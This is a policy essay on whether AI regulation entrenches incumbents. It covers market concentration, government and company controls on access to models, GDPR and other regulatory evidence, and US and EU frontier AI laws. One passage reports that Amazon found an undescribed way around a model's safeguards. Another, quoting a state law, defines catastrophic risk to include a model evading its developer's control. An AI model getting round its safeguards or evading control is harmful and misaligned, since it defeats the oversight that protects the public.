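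Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of companies' market shares in percentage points. A monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal companies score 1,000. The merger guidelines that US antitrust agencies issued in 2023 treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. In July, Anthropic had about 30 percent of Vercel's tokens, DeepSeek 25, OpenAI 13 and Google 11, with smaller developers sharing the rest, which gives an index between about 1,800 and 2,000. Measured by spending, the index is at least 4,200, because Anthropic's 65 percent share alone contributes that much. Vercel is only one service, and its data leaves out people who pay for a ChatGPT subscription, but the gap between the two scores is too large to be a quirk of the data.

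Customers on Vercel's service can easily switch suppliers. Google's share of tokens there fell from nearly 40 percent in April to 11 percent in July, while DeepSeek's rose from under 1 percent to a quarter. Vercel says changing models takes one line of code, though it has a business interest in saying so and its customers chose a service built for switching. Brookings describes lock-in as a cause of concentration, and Nagle also thinks a company that has built a lot of software around one closed model will find it costly to leave.

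The lead at the frontier also changes quickly, but among the same companies. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the index run by Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, on 28 October 2026. By mid-November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had replaced it, with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. Google opened Carbon only to selected users at first, so most people couldn't use the top-ranked model.

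New companies are entering the market, and they mostly publish their models' weights. Tunguz (2026) lists three releases from July 2026 alone: Moonshot's Kimi K3, a preview of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, and Inkling, from the American startup Thinking Machines. Nolan (2026), in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*, reports that more companies are looking beyond America for AI. These newcomers are not poor, though. Nolan also mentions that DeepSeek was seeking $7.4 billion from investors.

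Opponents of regulation are right that an unregulated market can become more open, at least for ordinary work, where access to cheap models has spread quickly. But supporters of oversight are right that access to building the strongest models has not spread in the same way. The lead moves among three American companies, and one of them receives most of the money spent through Vercel's service.

### Who may use the strongest models

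Anthropic released one model under two names in November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology, and anyone can buy it. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Claude Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

No law required Anthropic to do this. The restriction probably keeps some criminals away from a powerful hacking tool, which benefits the wider public. But it also creates the private gatekeeping that worries Konwinski. Anthropic decides which security firms get the tool, and a firm it turns down has to compete against others that have it. A water company that wants to test its own defences is neither a security firm nor a biomedical lab, so it may have to hire somebody on the approved list or settle for Fable.

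The federal government also controlled access to AI models in June 2026, and did not obviously do it better. On June 12, the Commerce Department issued an export-control order covering the previous versions, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Gold (2026) reported in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models* that the order barred all foreign nationals from using them, including Anthropic's own employees, and that Anthropic switched the models off for every customer. The government acted after Amazon found what officials described as a way around Fable's safeguards that gave it the abilities of Mythos. Anthropic called the method simple and said other public models had similar weaknesses. Amazon is an investor in Anthropic and also sells its own AI models, so it was not a disinterested inspector, whatever its motives.

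Two weeks later the government let Anthropic give Mythos to selected "trusted" American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the order entirely. Altman, whose company had limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request, objected in terms Andreessen might have used. He wrote that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he didn't like "the government picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

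Vercel's data show that the freeze disrupted many customers but left Anthropic the market leader. When Fable 5 returned in July, its daily traffic quickly recovered almost exactly to its old level, but nine in ten of the teams using it were new to it. Anthropic kept more than 60 percent of spending on Vercel's service in every month Vercel measured.

Many AI investors supported the Trump administration because they expected it to leave AI alone, but it has since set up a review process. According to Techdirt, developers may submit a model up to 30 days before release, and the government tests its hacking abilities against classified standards and shares it with federal agencies and trusted corporate partners. The process is voluntary and reportedly leaves out open models. Smaller labs complained about the secrecy in August. The process also gives the chosen partners a valuable head start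 on the newest models.

Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reported that by September Altman was calling the review of OpenAI's Astra model a "productive process". His tone may have changed because the process improved, or only because OpenAI had learned how to deal with it.

### The cryptography request

In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The NSA breaks foreign codes and helps protect American ones. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found in cryptography, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), published on 5 December, announced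 no pause. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks.

Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, responded in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026). She wants careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs.

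There is a case for the NSA's reported request, because security researchers normally tell a product's makers about a flaw before they tell the public, so that there is time to fix it. But suppose a hostile government would find the same weakness in a year. Secrecy helps if the small team spends that year designing replacements and warning the people who need them. If the research stops, or the NSA keeps the weakness secret to read other people's messages, defenders lose a year of preparation and the hostile government can still attack. Outsiders can't tell which would happen, and the NSA, which would decide, has a professional interest in codes it can break.

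Two companies and an intelligence service now hold the knowledge of the weaknesses. This resembles a milder form of the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues warn about, and it arose without any AI licensing law. Dwarkesh Patel drew a related lesson from an earlier dispute, in which the government placed a supply-chain restriction on Anthropic. He credits the company with helping to set a norm against mass surveillance, and concludes that the government has far more leverage over private companies than people realised. For example, it controls permits for new power plants, and data centres need electricity.

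### When regulation would concentrate access further

A rule raises concentration only if access ends up narrower than it would have been without the rule. A rule that drives a company out of business does not necessarily do this, because it may also hold back the leader. In a hypothetical market, the leader has 60 percent and four rivals have 10 percent each. If one rival leaves and its customers spread over the remaining companies in proportion to their size, the leader's share rises to about 67 percent.

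| What the rule does | Leader's share | Rivals' shares | Concentration index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | four at 10% | 4,000 |
| Drives one rival out | 67% | three at 11% | 4,815 |
| Costs the leader 10 points | 50% | four at 12.5% | 3,125 |
| Costs the leader 10 points, then drives one rival out | 57% | three at 14% | 3,878 |

In the last row, the market is slightly less concentrated than before, even though a company has disappeared. But the example makes regulation look better than it should. Anthropic's quick recovery in July suggests that a leader that is held back may not lose many customers for long. The index also leaves out companies that never start because of a rule, and they may be the biggest loss.

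Regulation would concentrate the building of frontier models only if it stopped somebody who would otherwise have reached the frontier. Audit fees are probably too small compared with training costs to do that, but a licence that an agency can refuse or delay might, as might a requirement that only companies with closed models can meet.

The risk of concentration is easier to measure in the use of models. On Vercel's service in July, four Chinese open-weight developers processed 36 percent of tokens. If a rule cut them off and their customers moved to the remaining companies in proportion to each company's size, Anthropic's share of tokens would rise from 30 to 47 percent, and the concentration index would rise from at most about 2,000 to at least 2,800. A rule that covered only the three leading American companies would not have this effect unless it became so strict that customers lost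 the models they wanted.

Restricting the strongest models is harder to judge, because companies already restrict them. Regulation would narrow access only if the government's list of approved users were shorter than the company's, or if officials gave places on it as favours. The government's list was shorter for two weeks in June, when it had no users on it.

Power over decisions depends on more than market share. If an agency can block a release, a company needs another party's agreement, so fewer models are released on one executive's decision alone. But the agency can also misuse this power, particularly if it can bargain in private or if its officials can use a model they withhold from everyone else. A regulator would concentrate decisions if it answered only to the president or took its advice mainly from the companies it supervised.

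Opponents of regulation still have to compare that regulator with the current system. In June, the Commerce Department switched off two of the world's strongest models without an AI law, a published standard or a hearing. An agency that had to give reasons and defend them in court might have less arbitrary power over AI than the government has now.

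## What regulation did to competition in other industries

Most AI laws are too new for anyone to measure their effect on competition, but economists have studied regulation in other industries for decades. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is an unusually good test case because it took effect on a single day, 25 May 2018, and covers more than 20 million firms.

The GDPR requires companies to have a legal ground for using personal data, such as the person's consent, to keep records, and to report breaches. Fines can reach €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The law covers small companies as well as large ones, so it is closer to what critics of AI regulation fear than a law that applies only to frontier developers would be.

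### Websites and their suppliers

Most websites rely on outside suppliers to place advertisements, count visitors or host videos. A visitor's browser contacts each supplier directly, so researchers can list a site's suppliers by visiting it. In *Privacy & market concentration* (2022), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg did this throughout 2018 for more than 27,000 popular sites, using a connection that made them appear to be in France.

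One week after the GDPR took effect, the average number of suppliers per website had fallen from 14.5 to 12.4. Sites tended to keep the big suppliers, and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of concentration rose by 17 percent, from 146 to 171. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a rival's, and dropped only one, kept Google's 98.9 percent of the time. The index is based on each supplier's share of all links between sites and suppliers, so it doesn't show whether prices or revenue rose.

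Concentration rose whether or not a site asked its visitors for consent, so consent pop-ups don't explain the increase. Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* that legal liability is a better explanation. Under the GDPR, a website can share legal responsibility for what its supplier does with personal data, so an owner worried about liability has a reason to choose a supplier with a large legal staff.

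Peukert and colleagues followed more than 110,000 websites from a year before the GDPR took effect to six months after. Google lost less business than its competitors, and its share of the whole market rose by 0.3 percentage points from 29.7 percent. It gained 1.4 points in analytics and 0.4 in advertising, and lost 1.1 points in video players and 0.4 in content delivery. These changes are small compared with the drop in Google's share of tokens on Vercel's AI service, which fell by almost 30 points in three months of 2026 with no new law to explain it.

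Peukert and colleagues are careful about claiming that the GDPR caused the changes, since something else could have happened at the same time. But one of their checks supports the claim, because piracy sites, which presumably don't worry much about data protection law, showed no significant change in their use of suppliers.

### Did the concentration last?

Mostly it did not. Johnson and colleagues compared the market before the GDPR with the market one week and 27 weeks after it took effect:

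| Type of supplier | Suppliers per site, 1 week | Suppliers per site, 27 weeks | Concentration, 1 week | Concentration, 27 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | −14.4% | +0.3% | +17.3% | +0.6% |
| Advertising | −24.1% | −6.3% | +25.3% | +6.3% |
| Hosting | −9.7% | +5.0% | +2.3% | −1.5% |
| Audience measurement | −10.9% | −1.6% | +5.8% | −0.2% |
| Social media | −11.5% | −3.2% | +3.8% | −3.6% |

By the end of 2018 only advertising, among these four large categories, was still more concentrated than before.

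Concentration fell as websites went back to using more suppliers. This is good news for supporters of regulation if the market had adapted to the law, but some sites may have added suppliers because nobody was punishing them. European regulators repeatedly criticised the industry but issued no fines in it until December 2020, when France fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million. The increase in concentration persisted in advertising, the category that regulators criticised most. Concentration may therefore have faded because compliance did, in which case stricter enforcement would have preserved both. Johnson and colleagues can't settle this because they have no clean comparison group of unaffected websites, and sites had already been adding suppliers for years. They therefore put more weight on the figures from the first week.

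Longer-running evidence is more favorable to the GDPR. Miller, Lukic and Skiera (2024), in *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking*, compared European publishers with others until December 2019. They counted trackers, software that collects data on visitors. European publishers ended up with about four fewer trackers each, or 15 percent, than if they had followed the trend elsewhere. Suppliers with a high market share accounted for 2.4 of the lost trackers, and smaller suppliers for about 1.6. If the GDPR had been entrenching the largest suppliers, the smaller ones would be expected to lose more.

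The comparison has weaknesses. It covers only 294 publishers, and those outside Europe started with about 9 trackers each, against 17 for those in Europe, and then doubled their tracker count. When Miller and colleagues also accounted for visitors' locations, the estimated effect shrank from four trackers to 1.7.

*The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) finds that weekly visits to 6,387 websites fell by an average of 5 percent after three months and 10 percent after 18 months. The losses were concentrated among the smallest sites and deepened as enforcement increased. Nearly a quarter of the sites gained visitors, but small sites seem to have lost ground for longer than small suppliers did.

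### The missing apps

In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) tracked 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps per quarter fell by 47 percent.

A response from the University of Oxford (2022) pointed out that Google was clearing old and low-quality apps out of its store at the time. The number of apps began to fall more than a month before the GDPR applied. Apple's store, which had always removed outdated apps, lost only about a tenth of its apps over the following quarters and had already been shrinking at a similar rate. The Oxford researchers concluded that the study largely measured Google's clean-up. They seem to be right about the apps that disappeared, or at least the GDPR's share of that third is unknown.

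Their objection is weaker against the finding about new apps, because by late 2018 the number of new apps had halved on Apple's store as well, which Google's clean-up can't explain. The decline started before May 2018 on both stores. Janßen and colleagues attribute this to developers anticipating the law, although a maturing market could produce a similar decline. In their survey of 650 German developers, one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already developed.

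The study's most useful result for the AI debate is that the number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the number of new apps overall. Losing only apps that would have failed would do little harm, but developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed, so a regulation that discourages the least promising projects also prevents some hits. Janßen and colleagues estimate that the GDPR would eventually cut the benefit consumers get from apps by 32 percent. They attribute the whole decline in new apps to the GDPR, so the estimate is probably too high.

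### Small firms and the price of data

Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, studied firms in general, using seven years of records from a large cloud-computing company to compare European firms with similar American ones. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the European firms stored 26 percent less data and used 15 percent less computing.

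They inferred from these choices that the law had acted like a 22 percent rise in the cost of data, with a 29 percent rise for the smallest fifth of firms and a 14 percent rise for the largest fifth. Critics of regulation predict this pattern.

The effect on a firm's total costs was much smaller, because most firms spend far more on other things than on data. Production costs rose by about 0.6 percent for software companies and 0.1 percent for manufacturers. A software company that spends €10 million a year would pay about €62,000 more. Even if a small competitor's costs rose by twice that percentage, the difference would rarely decide which company survived.

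However, the cost estimates cover only firms that were using the cloud both before and after the law, so they leave out firms that closed or never started. They also leave out multinationals and one-off costs such as hiring lawyers to rewrite a privacy policy. Surveys that Demirer and colleagues cite put the cost of compliance from $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses to $70 million for large ones. By those figures, large firms pay about 40 times as much, which is a lighter burden only if their revenue is more than 40 times as large.

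### Regulation in the United States

Germán Gutiérrez and Thomas Philippon studied 40 years of US industries in *The Failure of Free Entry* (2019) to see whether regulation had made the whole economy less competitive. New firms normally enter an industry when its existing firms are worth much more than it would cost to replace their assets, because that is a sign of good profits. They found that this was true until the late 1990s but not afterwards. Regulation and lobbying explained the change, while technology and the growing advantages of size did not. Regulation held back small firms compared with large ones, particularly in industries that lobbied heavily.

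Their measure of regulation counts restrictive words such as "shall" and "must" in federal rules, and a long rule isn't necessarily a strict one. Nathan Goldschlag and Alex Tabarrok had used similar data in *Is Regulation to Blame for the Decline in American Entrepreneurship?* (2018) and found that regulation mostly wasn't to blame.

In *Regulatory Costs and Market Power* (2023), Shikhar Singla tried to measure costs more directly by using machine learning to extract compliance costs from the documents behind every significant federal regulation from 1970 to 2018. He found that rising costs reduced sales and profits at small firms and increased them at large ones. He attributes between 31 and 37 percent of the rise in market power to regulation. If he is right, regulation contributed substantially, but other factors explain most of the increase. Any errors in the cost estimates he started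 from would also affect his figures.

*The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (2023), by Francesco Trebbi, Miao Ben Zhang and Michael Simkovic, uses data on occupations to estimate how much of each employer's wage bill goes to workers who deal with regulation. The average share from 2002 to 2014 was 1.34 percent. The share was highest for middle-sized employers, rising with size up to about 500 workers and then falling.

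One likely reason is that many US rules exempt the smallest firms, while the largest can spread a compliance department over thousands of workers. Demirer and colleagues found the smallest firms worst off under the GDPR, which gives small firms few exemptions. The two results suggest that exemptions help the smallest firms but shift the problem to companies that have just outgrown them. However, Trebbi and colleagues counted only a firm's own staff, and small firms often hire outside lawyers and accountants, so the study probably understates their burden.

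### Airlines and medicines

The Civil Aeronautics Board did more to protect incumbents than anything in the GDPR. Between 1950 and 1974 it received 79 applications from companies that wanted to start scheduled domestic flights and granted none. Pacific Southwest Airlines avoided the Board's control by flying only within California, and charged roughly half as much as regulated airlines for similar distances.

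Congress ended the Civil Aeronautics Board's control over airline routes and fares in 1978. New airlines appeared, many of them failed, and after several rounds of mergers four companies now carry most domestic passengers. Deregulation cut fares, but it didn't prevent concentration in an industry with high fixed costs.

The Federal Aviation Administration, the model for Amodei's June plan, kept its authority over safety throughout. Critics who compare the plan with the Civil Aeronautics Board therefore need to show that a safety test would turn into a limit on the number of firms.

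Drug approval is a better example for critics of AI regulation, because a safety regulator did reduce competition. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe, Congress required drug companies to prove that new medicines worked before selling them. Sam Peltzman measured the law's effects in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). The number of new drugs fell by more than half, and he found little sign that the law had kept ineffective drugs off the market. He estimated that the net loss to patients was equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on medicines.

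Lacy Glenn Thomas found in *Regulation and Firm Size* (1990) that drug safety regulation made small companies far less productive at research. Large companies' research productivity declined moderately, but they gained more from the reduced competition than they lost. This is probably the clearest case of a well-meant safety rule entrenching incumbents.

The harms avoided are harder to count. Thalidomide isn't one of them, since Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had kept it off the US market under the older law. But when the government had experts review about 3,400 products approved before 1962, they judged roughly 1,000 ineffective. Peltzman had inferred a drug's value from what people were willing to pay for it, but patients may keep paying for a drug that doesn't work.

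The same agency later helped open the market. After 1962, a company that wanted to sell a cheap copy of an old drug often had to repeat expensive trials. A 1984 law, the Hatch-Waxman Act, let the company rely on the original trials if it showed that its copy delivered the same ingredient to the body in the same way. Generic drugs rose from 19 percent of US prescriptions in 1984 to about 90 percent today. The law reduced a fixed compliance cost without lowering the safety standard. FDA approval probably also helped unknown manufacturers win customers, since patients don't need to have heard of a company to trust its pills.

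### How much capture is too much

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), argue that capture is a matter of degree. They call it strong when the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a completely new system. Under weak capture, the industry bends the rules in its favour, but the public still gains from having them. By that standard, the Civil Aeronautics Board looks strongly captured and was worth abolishing. The FDA has raised barriers for small companies, but few people would want to buy medicine without it.

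Carpenter and Moss also point out that an industry can capture a regulator to weaken its rules, whereas Stigler's theory is mostly about industries that want protection from newcomers. The Boeing 737 MAX is a recent example of what weakened oversight can lead to. The Federal Aviation Administration had let Boeing employees do much of the plane's certification, and 346 people died in two crashes. The agency may have trusted Boeing too much rather than been fully captured, but none of the harm came from keeping competitors out.

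They want anyone who alleges capture to give stronger evidence, showing what the public interest required, that policy moved away from it, and that the industry intended and caused the shift. Few of the accusations against Anthropic go beyond the company's motives. The book also describes ways to limit capture, such as outside review of an agency's decisions and officials whose job is to represent consumers.

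### What carries over to AI

The evidence on small firms applies least to frontier AI developers. There are millions of website owners and app makers, and a few thousand euros can determine whether one of them continues. For the handful of companies that train frontier models, a cost like the GDPR's would be small compared with what they spend on computing, as would a $20 million audit. Economists also couldn't measure a fall in entry among frontier developers, because too few new ones appear each year.

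Companies that build products on someone else's model are much more like the app developers. If AI rules applied to them, the loss of apps would be a fair warning of what could happen, including the loss of future successes.

If AI were regulated, businesses would probably prefer large AI suppliers, as website owners preferred large suppliers after the GDPR. If a law made a bank jointly responsible for the behaviour of the AI model it uses, the bank's lawyers would feel safer with a famous developer than with a startup, even if the startup's model were better. This could happen even if lawmakers exempted every small developer from the rules, because the pressure would come from the developers' customers.

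Regulatory delays could do more harm in AI than in drugs because AI changes faster. A medicine can sell for decades, so a year's delay takes up a modest part of its commercial life, but the same delay could exceed the commercial life of an AI model. However, the market for website suppliers recovered within seven months of the GDPR, and a market that changes as fast as AI might correct a regulator's mistakes sooner if the rule lets newcomers in.

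AI differs from medicines most in the possible harm. Peltzman weighed the medicines that patients lost against the money they would have wasted on useless ones, and both amounts are fairly ordinary. As an invented example, suppose people spend $500 billion a year on AI and a rule does as much damage as a 5 percent tax, the bottom of Peltzman's range. The rule then costs $25 billion a year. If its only benefit is to prevent a $1 trillion disaster, it must cut the yearly chance of that disaster by at least 2.5 percentage points to be worth having, which is a large reduction for an audit to achieve. For a $10 trillion disaster, a cut of 0.25 percentage points is enough.

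## What AI rules cost and whom they cover

No AI safety law in force today is likely to burden the market as much as a 5 percent tax would, mainly because the strictest duties apply to so few companies. California, New York and Illinois have passed safety laws for frontier developers, and the European Union has rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks. The table also includes the FRONTIER Act as introduced in the House in July 2026.

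| Rule | Whom it covers | Main duties | Largest fines | Status | Smaller firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations to train; full duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Safety framework, release reports, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 | Mainly release and incident reports |
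| New York's RAISE Act | Same as California | Safety framework, release reports, incident reports within 72 hours, ownership filing, share of the regulator's costs | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Starts January 2027 | Mainly release and incident reports; academic research exempt |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Same as California | New York's duties plus whistleblower protection and a yearly outside audit | Same as New York | Starts January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | Mainly release and incident reports |
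| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models; extra duties above 10^25 operations | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data; above the line, also testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | No exemption based on revenue |
| FRONTIER Act | Developers above 10^26 operations, in three tiers by revenue and AI spending | Release and incident reports; for larger tiers, framework, yearly audit and licensed verifier | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order | In committee; one sponsor is rewriting it | Lowest tier has release and incident reports |

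### What the laws require

The main duty in the three state laws is to publish a safety framework, a document in which a company explains how it will identify, measure and reduce catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the official name of SB 315, the model must also have done one of three things:

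- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision
- evaded the control of its developer or user

Each company writes its own framework, and the state can fine it for breaking its commitments, so it has a reason to promise little.

The three laws are similar enough to form a de facto national standard, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A company can use much the same framework for all of them, although it must report incidents to three agencies on two different deadlines.

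A company with less than $500 million in revenue has few obligations even if it trains a frontier model. It must publish a report with each release, which the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines as giving the company's website, contact details, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on use. Most companies would publish this information on a product page anyway. The fines for breaking the reporting rules in New York and Illinois apply only to large developers.

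Illinois and New York also bar large developers from building or operating a frontier model in the state until they have filed a statement about their owners and paid their share of the regulator's costs. The Illinois law does not let the agency turn a company away on safety grounds, as a licensing system could, and the fine for not filing is $1,000 a day.

The yearly audit in Illinois is the first of its kind, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026). The auditor can't have a financial interest in the company or a fee that depends on the result, but the company still chooses the auditor. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law's transparency rules, which include following its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass by following it.

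The FRONTIER Act would go further for the biggest companies. A developer counts as "very large" if it took in more than $5 billion over three years and spent at least $10 billion on AI development, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. It would have to hire a private verifier, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether its precautions make each model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The company would choose the verifier, as the Foundation for American Innovation notes. But the department would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate protection, unless the verifier had reported the problem and the company had failed to fix it.

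The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and the company could challenge either. Federal officials could restrict frontier models over catastrophic risk only through these orders. That limit might have prevented the improvised freeze on Anthropic's models in June, or officials might have imposed the freeze anyway by describing their reason as something else.

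The House had held no hearing on the bill by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan is now rewriting it to cover recursive self-improvement and more kinds of incidents, according to Lau and colleagues, so its details may change.

### Counting operations

The number of operations in a training run is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens in the training data. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, and calculating how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those parameters are counted.

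DeepSeek's V3, a Chinese open-weight model from December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. DeepSeek built its R1 model on V3 with some further training. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, listed R1 among the most capable models of March 2025. R1 was one of the models that worried lawmakers, but it probably fell below both thresholds.

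The American rules count the computation used for later changes to a model, such as fine-tuning (extra training that adapts it to a task), as well as for the original training run. A startup that fine-tunes another company's frontier model might therefore become a frontier developer itself. New York's law avoids this problem by covering only developers that have themselves used, or intend to use, enough computation to cross the threshold. The FRONTIER Act is less explicit, so a startup would want to know whether it would be covered before relying on another company's model.

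### How many companies

The first model trained with more than 10^25 operations was probably OpenAI's GPT-4, in 2023. By mid-2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26. Many models will soon exceed a threshold that only a few once did, though the number of companies will be smaller because many of the models will come from the same developers.

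In the United States, a revenue test limits how many companies the rules cover. An earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act, which its sponsors published in June 2026, would have applied to frontier developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI as companies that draft would have covered. The state laws use nearly the same test, so their full duties probably fall on those five and perhaps a few others.

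The number of companies the laws will cover later is easier to predict if the threshold moves with the technology. Kumar and Manning looked at a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Their middle forecast was that it would cover 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. But a developer couldn't be sure in advance whether the rule would cover it, because that would depend on what its rivals had trained.

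### Why a fixed line goes wrong

A fixed computation threshold covers smaller companies over time because computation gets cheaper. SB 1047 paired its threshold of 10^26 operations with a training cost of more than $100 million. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million today and the price fell by a quarter every year, the same training run would cost about $24 million in five years and less than $6 million in ten, which a university department might be able to afford.

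The revenue test reduces this effect in the United States, since a small company whose model exceeds the computation threshold gets only the light duties. The EU has no such test, so falling prices would bring small companies under its stricter rules. But the European Commission can change the threshold, and a company whose model exceeds it can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, meaning a risk large enough to affect society as a whole.

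Developers can also make very capable models without crossing the training threshold. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, explains that a model can become more capable after training if it reasons longer about each question or makes several attempts. Ansari suggests that a capability that would take 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in one that works this way. People can also build a modest model into an agent with tools and memory, or shrink a large model until it runs on an ordinary computer. Ansari concludes that training thresholds are still useful for a first screening but are not enough on their own.

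It is hard to set a threshold that spares small companies and still catches capable models, because raising it exempts more of those models and lowering it covers more of those companies. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require officials to review its thresholds at least every two years, taking account of more efficient methods and changes in training costs, but they could only raise the thresholds. If someone found a way to build a dangerous model with 10^24 operations, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

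Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds imperfect but often necessary, and recommend letting officials replace the measure itself as well as the number.

A threshold can also discourage growth. In France many labour laws apply only to companies with 50 or more employees, and unusually many companies stop at 49. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) estimated in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* that those laws cost as much as a 2.3 percent tax on labour.

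For an AI developer, the size of this effect depends on what compliance costs. Suppose a company sells just under $500 million a year and keeps 10 percent of that, about $50 million, as profit. If compliance costs $20 million, crossing the $500 million line will leave the company with less profit than before until its sales reach $700 million. If compliance costs $2 million, its sales need to reach only $520 million. A fast-growing AI company would probably pass either figure within a year or two, but a company with steady sales might prefer to stay below the line.

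### Judging the company

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that the law should regulate companies instead of models. They suggest applying the rules to companies whose total spending on AI research and development passes a threshold. Many of the worrying things a developer does, such as storing model weights insecurely or letting AI systems run its research, involve the whole company and may not concern any one model. With a spending threshold, a company also can't escape the rules by making each training run slightly smaller, and a startup stays exempt however cheap computation becomes.

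New York's original law identified large developers by computation, but its amended law uses revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The amendment also cut the maximum fines to a tenth.

A revenue test exempts a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell from the full duties in all three states. Between June and July, the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act partly fixed this by replacing the bill's $500 million revenue test with two tests covering a three-year period: at least $1 billion in spending on AI development and more than $50 million in revenue. Representative Scott Franklin, who supports the bill, said in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, that tying the rules to spending keeps them away from startups. But a laboratory that spent $5 billion and sold nothing would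 still be exempt from the framework and the audit, because they apply only to laboratories that meet both tests.

The bill also counts spending on security and evaluation towards the $1 billion threshold. A developer at $990 million that spent another $10 million on testing its models for danger would move into the stricter tier. Excluding that spending would stop the rule from discouraging such tests, but companies would then try to label ordinary research as safety work.

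A rule based on spending works only if dangerous models are expensive. DeepSeek's example suggests that a company can get close to the frontier with much less computation than the leaders use, and the rule would miss a company that did so cheaply. Governments would therefore still need some way to test models from companies that the rule exempts.

### What compliance costs

Opponents of AI regulation most often quote a figure of 17 percent, supposedly the cost that the EU AI Act adds to AI. It comes from a 2021 study for the European Commission by the Brussels think tank CEPS and two consulting firms. They assumed that a "high-risk" AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, cost €170,000 to develop, and estimated that meeting every requirement would add about €29,000, or 17 percent. They also assumed that the company was not already doing any of the required work, so 17 percent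 is closer to a maximum than an average.

The Commission's estimate for the same kind of system was €6,000 to €7,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification, for a total of 5 to 9 percent. Neither estimate covers general-purpose models, because European lawmakers added those rules after 2021. People who quote 17 percent as the cost of regulating frontier AI, or as a cost on all AI spending, are therefore misusing the figure.

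The Computer & Communications Industry Association estimated that replacing state AI laws with federal rules would save the US government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast reports that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue the association expects if businesses adopt AI faster, so 94 percent of the estimate depends on the association's assumptions about adoption. The estimate also covers every state AI law, including the many unrelated to frontier models.

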